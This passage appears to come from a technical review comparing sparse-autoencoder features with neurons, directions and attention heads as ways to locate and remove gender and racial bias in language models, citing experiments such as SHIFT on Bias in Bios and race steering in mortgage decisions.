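*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) compares such features with neurons using a deliberately biased classifier, which predicts a person's profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The training data came from a collection of biographies called Bias in Bios and contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

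The repair method, SHIFT, uses gradients to find the features that influence the classifier. It found 67, and human judges marked 55 of them as irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. SHIFT then sets those 55 to zero. For comparison, the experimenters separately removed the 55 neurons and the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. Both of these selections relied on labels that SHIFT did not use.

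| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of their profession, and the ideal is 50%. Because the four groups are equally large, we can also calculate the classifier's average accuracy on male nurses and female professors, who break the stereotype. It equals the profession accuracy minus the gender accuracy plus 50 points. This average rose from 24.5% to 52.3% with the neurons removed, and to 84.2% with the features removed.

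This is strong evidence for features, although the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the experimenters set the features to zero but the neurons to their mean. People could also interpret the features but essentially none of the neurons, so the experimenters could not run SHIFT on neurons.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on larger models. They also tried CircuitLasso, their own way of choosing features, which fits a linear model that gives most features zero weight. The table shows profession accuracy.

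| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |

In the Gemma models, removing features brought gender accuracy close to 50% but raised profession accuracy much less than in Pythia, because the original classifier had relied almost entirely on gender. A new classifier trained on the remaining features did very well. Retraining alone would not have worked, since the original classifier was trained on the same kind of biased data. But in the largest model, the concept bottleneck, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concepts and doesn't use learned features, came within about two points of the retrained classifiers.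 Learned features therefore had a much smaller advantage there than in Pythia.

### When features are missing, duplicated or lopsided

Learned features have some of the same problems as neurons. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), removing the top 20 gender features had less effect when several autoencoders were pooled. According to the paper, the pool probably contained more than 20 similar features, and the remaining ones still carried the signal. A feature can also respond to a property without influencing the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes features that respond to the input from those that affect the output, and finds that steering works well only when the right features are selected.

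An informal forum post, *Micro-experiment*, describes a difference between male and female features in Gemma-2-2B. After "Mary was a young", features related to gender supplied 73.8% of the activation for "woman", but after "John was a young" they supplied only 28.8% of the activation for "man". Slightly suppressing the female features changed "woman" to "man", while strongly suppressing the male ones never produced a female noun. The evidence comes from only two sentences, but it fits the masculine default that Sukumaran and colleagues found for French grammar. If the model defaults to male, removing every gender feature would not make it neutral.

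Sometimes the autoencoder finds no feature for a property that clearly affects the model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white people. The approval rates were almost identical, at 27.13% and 27.27%. Tripathy and Buckmann then averaged the differences between the paired hidden states in each layer to get a race direction for that layer.

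In Gemma, adding a large multiple of this direction in the middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white names into denials. Subtracting it from approved applications with Black names had little effect. Qwen2.5-14B showed the opposite pattern. The largest change in Gemma was 40 times the average difference between the groups, or roughly 40% of the size of the hidden state, so it doesn't show what the model would do in ordinary use.

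As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built directions from pairs of names within the same group, and these changed far fewer decisions. But these directions were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gives a weaker push. Directions of equal length would make a fairer control.

The two researchers searched four layers with sparse autoencoders, but the features that differed most between the paired applications had no recognisable connection to race. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features are too small to isolate it. A third possibility is that the direction contains other associations with the names, which no one would label as race.

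### Neurons measured in a better place

The advantage of features over neurons depends partly on which numbers count as neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons wrongly used the outputs of the feed-forward blocks instead of the neuron activations inside them. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of a block's 4,096 outputs is a weighted sum of 14,336 neuron activations. No activation function acts on each output separately, so nothing gives any single output a special meaning.

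Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject–verb agreement, for example whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They kept a small set of units, set each of the others to its mean, and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the middle values instead of the outputs. When they also used a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as learned features. Using neurons also avoids the error that autoencoders introduce, since their reconstruction always loses part of the hidden state.

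In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for useful groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded which neurons influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that often influenced the same predictions. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

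They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while zeroing six random ones usually had almost no effect. Keeping the six, plus four others that rank among the most influential neurons on more than 20% of prompts, and zeroing the remaining 86,006 neurons in those layers gave a median of only 0.053. The six are largely redundant, so removing any one of them has almost no effect.

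Such groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and for the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The other prompts may depend on computations spread over more neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups. The examples are mostly grammar, formatting, copying and arithmetic, where the correct continuation is clear. Stereotypes are looser associations, so they may be less concentrated. The result for agreement still means the profession classifier needs a new comparison, with neurons from the middle of the feed-forward blocks.

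### Gender in embeddings and attention heads

Even the right neurons may be only part of how gender information reaches the model's prediction. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) explains that attention matters because GPT-2 predicts the next word from the hidden state at the last token. If the last word doesn't indicate gender, that information must come from earlier words, and only attention heads can move it.

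*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traces this path in five search models. These models turn a query and a document into two lists of numbers and multiply the lists together to score the match. The researchers used 118 queries, such as "career opportunities nurse", and male, female and neutral versions of documents. Neutral versions tended to score highest, followed by male and then female versions.

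They copied activations from one version of a document into another and measured how much the score changed. The gendered word already had an effect at the embeddings, before the first layer. This follows from the method, as it did for Vig and colleagues, because swapping a word's embedding amounts to swapping the word. The results for later layers are more informative. In the DistilBERT models, five attention heads in the last two layers passed on much of the difference, and replacing their outputs with the mean reduced that difference.

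The reduction failed for some of the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions. In many of these cases, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?" A document that contains "partner" matches this query better than one that contains "husband", for reasons unrelated to bias. The same heads also paid more attention to words from the query when the document was relevant, so these heads seem to combine gender with term matching, which a search engine needs.

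Chen and colleagues also tried adding and subtracting a gender direction at both ends of the path. At the embeddings, both changes shrank the difference between male and female versions, which could be true neutralisation or just noise. At the late heads, one change favoured female versions and the other favoured male ones. Intervening there gives more control, but the direction may also affect how well the model matches queries to documents.

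Chen and colleagues focused on attention because it had the largest effects, but their preliminary results suggest that the feed-forward blocks may also play a role. A search limited to feed-forward blocks can miss components that carry the signal, even if it ranks every neuron in those blocks correctly.

### A fair comparison

Counting units makes interventions on directions and features look smaller than they are. Removing one neuron changes one activation, while removing one direction can change every number in the hidden state. Choosing a 500-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional state also involves 500 × 1,548 = 774,000 independent parameters, so alignment search has far more freedom to fit its training examples than a ranking of neurons does. A random subspace is a weak control for this freedom because it involves no fitting. A better control would use the same search to reproduce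 the effect of exchanging names within one racial group.

Removing a direction has an advantage over removing neurons when gender is spread across neurons. In the two-neuron layer, it can remove gender without affecting education, which no choice of neurons can do. But the direction depends on the examples used to find it. If the women in them are also less educated than the men, the average difference between women and men will include education, and removing it will damage the information about both. Ranking neurons using the same examples would have the same problem.

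A model may also still encode gender internally after its output has been debiased. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a probe could learn gender from each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. Gender was easiest to extract from the last layer. Some debiasing methods made it even easier to extract while reducing bias in the model's predictions. Methods built into the original training worked better than those applied afterwards. A new classifier trained on representations that still encode gender could bring the bias back, as with the frozen layers in Du and colleagues' work.
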